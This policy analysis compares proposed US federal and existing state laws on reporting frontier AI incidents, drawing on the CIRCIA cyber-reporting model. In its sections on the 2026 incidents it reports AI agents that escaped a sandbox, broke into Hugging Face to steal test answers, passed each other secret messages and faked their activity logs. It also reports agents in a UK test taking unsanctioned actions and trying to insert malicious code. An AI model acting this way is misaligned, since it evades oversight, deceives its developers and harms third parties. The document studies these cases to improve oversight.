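| Reportable event | Attempts to evade human control, theft or attempted theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, deception of the developer |
| Clock | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Emergency rule | Faster report to Commerce, on a timetable the Secretary sets | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
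| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| State access | None | State attorneys general may opt in to receive copies |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State reporting duties | Stay in force | States may not impose "new substantive obligations" |

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Developers would have sent incident reports to the director of a Commerce Department center for AI standards. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill with four cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech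 pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that they cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident by the same four kinds of event as the state laws, but it omits their requirement that a theft of weights or a loss of control lead to death or injury. A developer would therefore have to report stolen weights within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, and an AI office could learn of the theft before the thief used the model.

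The wider definition has its own problems. It covers any unauthorized access to weights, which, read literally, includes an engineer opening the wrong folder. It also leaves "loss of control" undefined. In the summer's most serious public incident, a July 2026 test at Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people, but staff stopped them within about an hour of finding out. Developers could disagree about whether this was a loss of control or a test that went badly, and therefore about whether it was reportable.

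The 72-hour clock starts when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, the same trigger Illinois uses. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. However, the 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the emergency rule. A developer could read this to mean that telling law enforcement replaces the report to Commerce. The new office would then miss the most dangerous incidents, which the sponsors surely did not intend. Congress could prevent this by requiring both reports.

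A report must give the event's date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation. Congress would set the definition and the reporting deadline in the statute, so a slow rulemaking could not delay them as it has under CIRCIA. The provisions for the office are weaker. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, observes that a single line in the definitions creates the position of Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting mechanism and write several sets of regulations. If the mechanism were late, developers would be required to report before there was anywhere to file.

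### State access and preemption in the July bill

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary "may" write procedures for this but has no deadline, so an official who disliked the idea could delay it. The bill also sets no time limit for forwarding a report to a state. The offices that now run the state programs, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, would receive reports only if their attorney general passed them on.

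Opting in also gives a state attorney general the power to enforce the duty. That official or the US Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that hid an incident for a month could owe about $30 million. That is far more than the maximum penalty under the state laws for a first violation. While a federal suit was pending, no state could file its own over the same violations, and any state suit already filed would be paused.

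The bill does less to protect developers' incident reports. It directs the Under Secretary to limit access to people who need to know, but its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only the reports of outside verification organizations. Section 4, which contains the reporting duty, also has no equivalent of CIRCIA's bar on using a report as evidence. A state could therefore use a developer's report to Commerce about a failed safeguard to support a lawsuit.

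Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, one of which is incident reporting. The bill does not define "new". On a narrow reading, the word refers to requirements that states adopt after the federal law passes, so the existing California, New York and Illinois laws would survive. On a broader reading, it refers to anything beyond what federal law requires. The ban on *enforcing* such requirements favors the broader reading because it covers existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan also favors it, naming those three state laws as the clause's targets. But judges start with the statutory text, and a summary from the sponsors would not bind them, so a state could reasonably go to court over the meaning of "new".

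The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years. Section 9 has no expiry date, but it covers fewer subjects. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, which should include their data breach laws. They could also regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases of AI systems.

The ban on state reporting duties has no start date, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the bill became law. Commerce would then have up to 180 days to open the federal reporting channel. If the president signed such a bill on March 1, 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their duties that day, while Commerce would have until August 28 to open its channel. For almost six months, a developer whose model injured someone might have to tell only the police, and only if the danger continued. A clause that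 kept state duties in force until the federal channel accepted its first report would close this gap.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill only on reporting on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Moran thought that separating the reporting requirement from broader AI legislation could win it bipartisan support and faster consideration, PYMNTS wrote, citing Reuters.

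The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to report an event within seven days of when it knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred. The Secretary could shorten this period and would have to require faster reports of any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Developers would also have to send updates as they learned more, whereas the states and the FRONTIER Act make such updates optional.

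Its list of reportable events is much longer than the FRONTIER Act's. A developer would have to report a model's attempts to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems, as well as any attempt to steal weights that had a credible prospect of success. The bill also covers capabilities that have not yet caused an incident, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure at a scale that could seriously threaten the public. The list also includes evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

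Near misses count if only luck, or somebody outside the company, prevented serious harm. In the British test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the person reviewing the code rejected it. That reviewer was a third party, not one of the developer's safeguards, so the event would be reportable if the code was reasonably likely to cause a qualifying incident and would have posed a serious risk. The bill excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but only if the evaluation alone caused it and it does not indicate how the model would behave in normal use. Anthropic would have struggled to rely on this exclusion, because the institute had not designed the test to provoke deception.

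Like the state laws, the bill depends on the developer finding out about the incident. No developer would have to report anything until the Secretary had written regulations naming the covered models and companies. The bill gives the Secretary 180 days to write them. CISA's experience with a similar choice suggests that the Secretary could miss this deadline, although there are far fewer AI developers than organizations in critical infrastructure.

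Moran's protections for those who report incidents closely follow CIRCIA's limits on disclosing reports publicly or using them in court or regulation. Officials could still act to prevent harm, penalize a failure to report, and build a case on information they obtained independently.

States would not get copies of the reports, because the Secretary may share them only with other federal agencies. The bill also has no clause displacing state reporting duties, so a developer whose model injured someone would still send separate reports to New York and Illinois. Because Moran's protections would not cover those state reports, a lawyer worried about a lawsuit by the Illinois attorney general would gain little from them.

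### Later bills and drafts

By the fall, opinion in Congress was split over state law. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic was meanwhile showing lawmakers its own draft, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would displace the three state frontier laws, as the FRONTIER Act would, and also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

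Anthropic's draft sets a deadline for the independent evaluators who would examine a company's models, separate from the deadlines for developers. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell Commerce, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes Politico's article. Because these reports would follow the evaluators' schedule, they could not warn anyone about a theft that happened between two assessments. After critics attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called its wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

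Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that three proposals from November and December would not preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan, who had sponsored the July bill with its ban on state duties, released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

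The MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ mainly in how much control they would impose before a model's release. The MONITOR Act would require the government to approve each advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act would make incident reporting mandatory and back its rules with civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for her state to set safeguards.

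If Congress set a 72-hour deadline and displaced only weaker state rules, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois could argue that their 72-hour duties were no weaker. A state law can also be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. The Illinois law has the same deadline as the July bill, but its definition of an incident leaves out thefts that hurt nobody. Congress would have to decide whether to compare laws as a whole or clause by clause, and that choice would determine how many forms a developer had to file.

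### CISA as the recipient

Congress could instead direct AI incident reports to CISA. A developer in a covered sector will probably have to report stolen weights to CISA anyway once CIRCIA's final rule takes effect. Under the July FRONTIER Act, it would also have to report the theft to Commerce, because section 4 has no exception for companies that report to another agency.

CIRCIA's exception for similar reports would not easily solve this, because the bill's 72-hour deadline leaves Commerce no time to forward a report to CISA, the same problem that credit unions and defense contractors face. Commerce's form would also have to cover CISA's much longer list of questions. Congress could avoid both problems by letting one report to either agency satisfy both laws and having a shared portal send it to both at once.

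If CISA were the only recipient, a developer whose model weights were stolen would file one federal security report instead of two. The agency already runs a reporting portal and knows how to warn other possible victims. But it would need new legal authority for many AI incidents. A model that deceives its developer during training, for example, has not necessarily caused a cyber incident as CIRCIA defines it. CISA would also have to recruit people who understand model behavior while it was still filling hundreds of vacancies.

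Commerce has its own capacity problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for assessments before a model's release would bind developers only in proportion to the staff and tools of CAISI, the department's AI center. Incident reports take less work than full assessments, and the institute counts only about five frontier labs, but the office would still need someone able to read reports on nights and weekends. The institute also compares the term "critical safety incident" with CIRCIA's still unsettled definition. Congress would face this difficulty whichever agency it chose.

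CISA seems the better first recipient for reports of thefts and other attacks on developers, and Commerce for reports of harmful behavior by a model. A developer may not know in the first hours which kind of event it faces, which is a good reason to give it one form and let the government sort the reports.

### California's route without preemption

States can also remove duplicate reports themselves. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a developer can then comply with the federal requirement instead of the state's. The designated text's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the text must be intended to "assess, detect, or mitigate" catastrophic risk.

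A developer that wants to use this route must declare its intent to the office. It then counts as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

This is deemed compliance, like CIRCIA's exception, but California made it much easier to use.

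| | CIRCIA's exception | California's clause |
|---|---|---|
| What must match | Each report's information and timing | The reporting standards |
| Who must act | CISA and the other agency, by signed agreement | The Office of Emergency Services, by regulation |
| Must the office that gives up its report receive a copy? | Yes, within its own deadline | No |
| What the reporter must do | Confirm that an agreement covers its report | Declare its intent |
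| Failure to file the other report | CISA can demand the information | Violation of the state law |

Whether California receives copies of reports makes the biggest difference. The state could designate a federal law that doesn't require any reports to be sent to it, so it needs neither a data-sharing agreement nor a joint portal. But it might then never see a report. The July FRONTIER Act's opt-in would reduce that risk if the Under Secretary wrote the procedures for it and California's attorney general used them.

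The July bill, leaving aside its ban on state duties, would probably meet California's test for a federal standard. Its deadline is shorter, its definition is wider, and its stated subject is catastrophic risk. Moran's bill is less certain to meet the test. Its seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, and its list of events is longer, but the Secretary might not designate every company that California covers. The list also has no separate entry for harm that a model has already caused, though most such cases would fall under an entry for dangerous behavior or capabilities.

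Federal guidance can qualify for designation, so California might not have to wait for Congress. If the White House's Super Intelligence Force followed its October reporting mandate with written guidance, and the definition and deadline were at least as strict as California's, the state could designate that guidance. The office could not make this comparison from an announcement that lacked those details.

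California's decision would cover only the reports owed under California law. New York and Illinois would each have to accept the federal report under their own laws. New York's AI office can at least make regulations. In Illinois, developers owe reports to two officials, and both would have to agree. If one state refused, the developer would have a second form to file and possibly a second definition of an incident to apply.

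### How many reports each design would leave

The example is again the listed developer whose weights were stolen, with all three state laws and CISA's proposed rule in force. The counts for an injury include the call to the police, on the assumption that the danger continues.

| Federal design | Nobody hurt | One person hurt |
|---|---|---|
| No federal AI law | 3 | 8 |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, if it displaces the state laws | 4 | 5 |
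| AI Incident Reporting Act | 4 | 9 |
| The July bill's reporting duty as a floor, with state duties unchanged | 4 | 9 |
| The same floor, if all three states accept the federal report | 4 | 5 |

In every design, the theft that hurts nobody leads to one more notice than before, but that notice is the most useful one because it goes to an office that works on AI. When somebody is hurt, displacing state law and acceptance by the states each save four notices compared with a plain floor. Neither produces a single channel, because the developer still has to deal with the police, CISA, the SEC and the EU's AI Office, and the July bill's section on state law doesn't affect any of them.

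### The argument for a ceiling

Obernolte argues for a ceiling so that developers have one national standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents uniform rules on transparency, auditing and reporting as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Developers release the same model in every state, so a flaw found in one state is present in the others. A single definition would let analysts compare incidents without working out which state's rules each report followed. It would also spare the developer's engineers from answering several governments while trying to regain control of a model.

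The three states share one definition of an incident, so opponents of a ceiling can fairly reply that the patchwork hardly exists. But the definitions may diverge, because New York's AI office can add reporting requirements and the author of California's law wants it to cover more incidents. If ten states each made a sensible change, a developer could face ten definitions. A ceiling is therefore easier to defend as a way to prevent that divergence than as relief from the present burden.

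The more serious objection is that a ceiling makes federal mistakes hard to correct. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI told Hashim that if Congress displaces many state safety laws, "the least you can do" is create federal rules that can evolve. Purser was criticizing Anthropic's draft, which would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators. The July FRONTIER Act is more flexible about evaluation but not about incidents. Its Under Secretary could ask for more information in each report and raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but could not lower those thresholds or add new kinds of reportable incidents. If the definition of "loss of control" turned out to exclude cases like the British test, only Congress could change it.

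These views can overlap considerably. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, yet judged it worse than nothing as written because of its "sweeping preemption". The July bill's narrower clause partly answers that criticism by limiting the ban to subjects on which the federal law sets its own rules, so states would mostly lose powers that a federal official had gained. That trade-off is reasonable only if the federal office opens and functions.

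### The argument for a floor with shared copies

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer want a federal floor, as does a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute. The coalition argued in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the letter, had made a similar objection to the June draft, according to ArcaMax. Steinhauser said a national standard should protect "at least as much as it preempts."

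The order of events is the best evidence for this view. Three states had enacted reporting duties before Congress passed any. When the summer's incidents exposed gaps in the states' definition, California's politicians could start work on a wider one immediately. Under a federal floor, a new California rule on failed attacks would bind developers as soon as it took effect, and Congress could copy it if it worked. Sharing the federal reports with states would help them see which gaps mattered.

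Developers can object that giving states a copy of the federal report does not remove the duty to file state reports. Unless states also agree to accept the federal report in place of their own, a federal floor only adds another form. And because few companies will build a separate process for each state, the strictest state may in effect set the rule for the whole country, though voters elsewhere have no say in it.

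Wider sharing also creates a security risk. An incident report may describe how a thief got in or which safeguard a model evaded, and fifty state offices are harder to secure than one federal office. Congress could limit the risk by giving every state that opts in a short notice at first, and the technical details only on request, through the federal system. Emergency planners in Sacramento would need to know quickly that someone had stolen a model, but they would rarely need to know the exact flaw.

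Combined with clauses like California's, a floor could cut reports as much as a ceiling, as the count above shows. But if California widened its own definition beyond the federal one, the federal law would no longer be equivalent, the state's office would have to withdraw its designation, and developers would go back to filing twice. A state's freedom to improve on the federal rule therefore conflicts with the goal of a single report. A state could ease this conflict by accepting the federal report for every incident the federal rule covers and asking for a separate report only for the rest.

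### The argument for several recipients

Lawmakers keep choosing to send incident reports to more than one recipient, though no bill has promoted this as a goal. Illinois requires reports to both an emergency agency and its attorney general. Even the July FRONTIER Act sends reports of imminent danger to the police and reports of other incidents to Commerce. Some companies on GAO's September 2025 panel also distrusted a single cyber authority because they feared it would not understand any industry well.

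Each recipient can do something the others cannot. The police can look for a thief and warn a particular victim, an attorney general can sue a developer that lied, and an AI office can work out whether a competitor's model has the same flaw. Sending reports to several recipients also protects against neglect. If a federal office were short of staff, or its leaders did not want to confront a powerful company, a state that had received its own report could still act. This protection matters more for AI than for most industries because a handful of companies would supply almost all the reports and could lobby a single office intensively.

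The Colonial Pipeline attack illustrates the case against this arrangement. The company told the FBI, and CISA had to wait for the bureau to pass the news on. When reports go to several agencies, each can hold one piece of a pattern that none of them recognizes. Few officials can understand a technical account of a model's behavior, and spreading them over several offices would leave each office with too little expertise.

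Most of the benefits come from having several readers, which does not require several reports. A developer could send one form to Commerce, CISA and the relevant state offices at the same time, so none of them could suppress it. If a developer believes someone is about to die, however, it should phone the police, whatever else it has to file.

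## Where the comparison between cyber and AI incidents holds and fails

The main federal AI bills borrow from CIRCIA, including its 72-hour deadline and, in one case, its limits on using reports in court. How well these features would work depends on how closely AI incidents resemble cyberattacks. One event in the summer of 2026 was both an AI incident and a cyberattack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment with no internet access) through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off its filters against misuse. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

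CIRCIA's categories fit the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems well, but they are a poor fit for OpenAI's side of the event because OpenAI had to explain the behavior of its own models.

| Feature | Cyber incidents | AI incidents | Effect on a single AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a duty to report | 316,244 under CISA's proposed rule | About five frontier labs | Easier, but anonymity is harder |
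| Expected reports | About 70 a day | Very few under the state laws, more if near misses count | Easier |
| Existing federal duties | 45 at 22 agencies when the Council counted | No statute, but a White House mandate since October 2026 | Easier for now |
| Definitions | Familiar terms, disputed thresholds | Disputed terms and thresholds | Harder |
| Near misses | Excluded by CIRCIA | Much of the evidence so far | Harder |
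| Contents of reports | Security flaws, which companies can often patch | Also dangerous capabilities and flaws with no quick fix | Harder |
| Recipient's capacity | An experienced agency short of staff | Few officials who understand model behavior | Harder |

Much of the research on AI reporting draws on other industries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine US industries with established systems: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From the literature they built a framework of seven design choices, which they used to classify selected systems in those industries:

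- the goal, which can be learning from incidents or holding companies accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights;
- how close an event must come to causing harm;
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

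This method can show which designs are common and where they have had problems, but it cannot show that a design made an industry safer, because Wei and Heim chose the systems deliberately and did not fully compare their costs and benefits. They also left out attacks on AI systems, such as theft of model weights, so their findings apply mainly to harm that models cause.

### Few companies, few reports and few federal duties

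Much of CISA's proposed rule defines who must report. Defining that group would be far easier for an AI office, because there are few enough frontier developers that it could call each one to explain a new form.

Because there are so few frontier AI developers, it is harder to protect a reporter's identity. CISA can warn the public about an attack on a water utility without revealing which one. If an AI office described an incident at "a frontier developer", competitors could narrow it down to about five companies, and the type of model might identify the one involved. Removing names from a report would therefore reassure an AI company less than it reassures an airline pilot, who is one of many in the country.

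People outside those few companies may also learn of incidents first. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Wei and Heim compare AI to pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and laboratories each hold part of the information. An AI office that received reports only from developers would miss what such witnesses know.

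The number of AI incident reports should be manageable. In November 2026 the Governor of California referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Even several dozen incidents a month would be fewer than CISA expects in a day.

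That estimate depends on what counts as one incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An office could count this as one attack or as 700 unauthorized actions. A company's cyber incidents depend largely on how often criminals target it, while a developer's AI incidents may grow with the number of agents it runs. The rules should therefore let a developer group related actions into one report.

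AI's clearest advantage is the lack of older federal reporting duties. Congress could still create an AI channel before federal agencies build their own rules and forms, as agencies did for cyber incidents before CIRCIA. However, some federal duties will apply to AI anyway, and not only when weights are stolen. Carmakers already report certain incidents involving automated driving. If a medical device built on a frontier model injured a patient, the device maker might have to report to the Food and Drug Administration while the model's developer reported to an AI office.

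The opportunity is also shrinking. In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since joined them.

### Unsettled definitions

CISA and its critics disagree about how much harm makes a cyber incident "substantial", but they largely agree on what an intrusion or an outage is. AI laws rely on terms such as "loss of control" and "deception", whose basic meanings are still disputed.

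The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category in the three state laws could cover it. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had hidden their actions from OpenAI. Even if the agents had, the deception would count only if it also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought would be the hardest requirement to meet.

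On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, the AI research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Those findings make deception much easier to argue, but the risk requirement must still be met. Officials may have known more than the public did in early August, but the sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that a developer must establish complicated facts before it has a duty to report, even though the report is meant to reveal those facts.

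Experience elsewhere suggests that companies will use such uncertainty to avoid disclosure. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers facing unclear federal disclosure rules denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same problems investigators had identified. Wei and Heim also cite a study of state data breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key, and states that closed this loophole had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The Council's suggested exception for encrypted data would need careful wording for the same reason.

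A reporting duty also depends on the developer noticing the event. In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor for serious incidents, such as break-ins, while they train and evaluate models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thought the request might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. That motive is plausible, since OpenAI says its own new safeguards have been costly. The proposal still addresses a real gap, because a deadline that runs from discovery never starts if the company doesn't detect the incident.

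### Near misses

CIRCIA's exclusion of near misses makes sense for most cyberattacks, because completed attacks are common enough to study. AI has produced fewer harmful incidents, so officials have to learn much more from near misses.

Hospital data give some idea of how often safety incidents cause harm. In one study cited by Wei and Heim, fewer than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. At that ratio, ten harmful AI incidents a year would imply 3,000 near misses, or about eight a day. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern, but even this high estimate is well below the workload CISA expects.

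Recognizing a near miss is harder than handling the volume of reports. Nuclear regulators reduce the problem by listing specific failures that must be reported. In 2024 an American utility had to report that a plant's secondary containment, a barrier against the release of radiation, had not worked for eight hours, even though there was no sign that the reactor was about to melt down. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever a model leaves its sandbox or enters an outsider's system without permission. Both tests would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI would not have had to decide whether its models had been deceptive.

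Not all such reports need a 72-hour deadline. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reporting for many events, with a rapid response only for the most severe. A developer could send a short notice while containing the problem and a fuller account afterwards. This approach would suit events that are mainly useful for their lessons, but it would be too slow for stolen weights or an ongoing attack.

### Sensitive contents and the people who read them

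Cyber incident reports are sensitive because they describe weaknesses that criminals could use, and AI incident reports can stay sensitive for longer. Wei and Heim note that companies can often patch security flaws, while developers may find it harder to correct a model's behavior. A report that explained how to get weapons instructions from a model could remain dangerous until the developer retrained or withdrew the model. The report might also reveal trade secrets about training, but other developers need some of the information in it to check their own models.

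An AI office could limit what a thief would find in its database by collecting only a summary of each incident and requiring the developer to preserve the rest, as CISA's proposed rule does with much of a victim's evidence. Analysts with security clearance could then inspect the most dangerous material at the developer's offices. This would be slower than reading a full report, and it would work only if the office had a legal right to see the evidence.

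It would also need people who can understand that evidence. Despite its vacancies, CISA has experienced analysts, and MITRE ATT&CK provides a common vocabulary for attackers' methods. Wei and Heim found no agreed way to classify or investigate AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena write that to judge the Hugging Face attack, officials would need to know how secure the sandbox was, what prompts and incentives the models had, and how long OpenAI took to detect and stop them. California's short form does not cover any of this, and few emergency officials would know how to check the answers.

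Cal OES, which receives California's reports, has put its AI portal on the page of its cybersecurity center (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). That is a sensible place for reports of stolen model weights, but less obviously so for reports of deceptive models. A California Legislature analysis found that the office still had 23 disaster reviews in progress, some dating back to 2017, though this is only indirect evidence of its capacity to handle AI reports because disaster reviews need different staff. The office has gained some expertise because a contributor to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, now works there. The study lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

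Officials who read incident reports in California may soon have more responsibility. In November the governor's office recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An official with that power could stop a harmless system because of a misleading report, or leave a dangerous one running after misunderstanding a serious report.

### Learning and accountability

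Wei and Heim found that reporting systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often require opposite designs. The prospect of a fine, for example, discourages voluntary reports. They suggest that pursuing both goals could require separate systems, which is a serious objection to a single channel.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role on July 21. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the attorney general sued, claiming that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI might have faced legal action even if it had stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach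 and investigators could have traced it. But what followed OpenAI's disclosure may make other developers less willing to disclose similar incidents.

The outside investigation also served learning more than accountability. METR and Redwood Research could study what the agents had done during an 18-day period. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, before that period began. A company that controls access can let outsiders study its model without letting them examine the company's own decisions.

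Aviation is the usual example of a reporting system that puts learning first. Since 1975, airline staff have voluntarily sent NASA more than two million reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, cannot use the reports for enforcement. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system.

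Railroads copied the arrangement, also with NASA as the recipient, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. A trusted recipient is not enough to get companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines to take part, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. AI companies also have almost no labor unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programs.

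Mandatory reporting can improve companies' behavior even when they dislike it. One study in Wei and Heim's review found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average, possibly by making companies more careful. But mandatory systems mostly cover severe harm, so they provide less information about near misses. In a survey, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Survey answers may not match behavior, but this result supports protecting voluntary reports.

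CIRCIA falls between these models because it requires reporting but limits how regulators can use the reports. An AI channel could use the same arrangement for its main reports and leave investigations of misconduct to an agency with its own powers. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid collecting reports that could make its own work look bad, which is another reason to separate the roles.

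### A regime for threats to national security

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system that would prepare for incidents before a model's release. The paper draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and the proposal has three phases:

1. The developer writes a *national security case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument is an incident.
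2. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates the response if the danger needs to be contained.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and relevant documents, and can require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

In Ortega's example, a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help a person without cyber expertise carry out a certain kind of attack on critical infrastructure. It then finds someone using the model for guidance in attacking an electricity substation. The claim is now doubtful, so the developer must report the event even if there is no power outage.

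This definition covers near misses and can change with each new model without an amendment to the law. It also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since each claim adds to what they may have to report. Ortega recognizes this and suggests that the government review each case before release. Ortega does not specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, so two developers could still treat the same event differently.

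As drafted, the proposal covers only models that a developer has released to the public. This leaves a large gap, since it would miss attacks such as the one on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write national security cases for internal use, and after the events of summer 2026 that looks necessary.

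The proposed agency would both learn from incidents and order changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does both for nuclear power, investigating incidents and writing the industry's safety rules. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, but only the FAA can change the rules. Separating the two roles for AI would make it easier for engineers to speak freely, though it could delay a fix that every developer needed at once.

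### CSET's federated system, two years later

In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a federated system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. A single authority would set minimum requirements, and other agencies and organizations would adapt them to their own fields. The system would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. An independent board would investigate the causes of significant incidents.

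CSET found no significant American legislation on AI incident reporting at the time. It warned that state initiatives would probably produce inconsistent data, as voluntary reporting had in healthcare. That warning has proved only partly right, because the three state laws share one definition. Their data should be fairly easy to combine, but the definition leaves out so much that there may be little of it.

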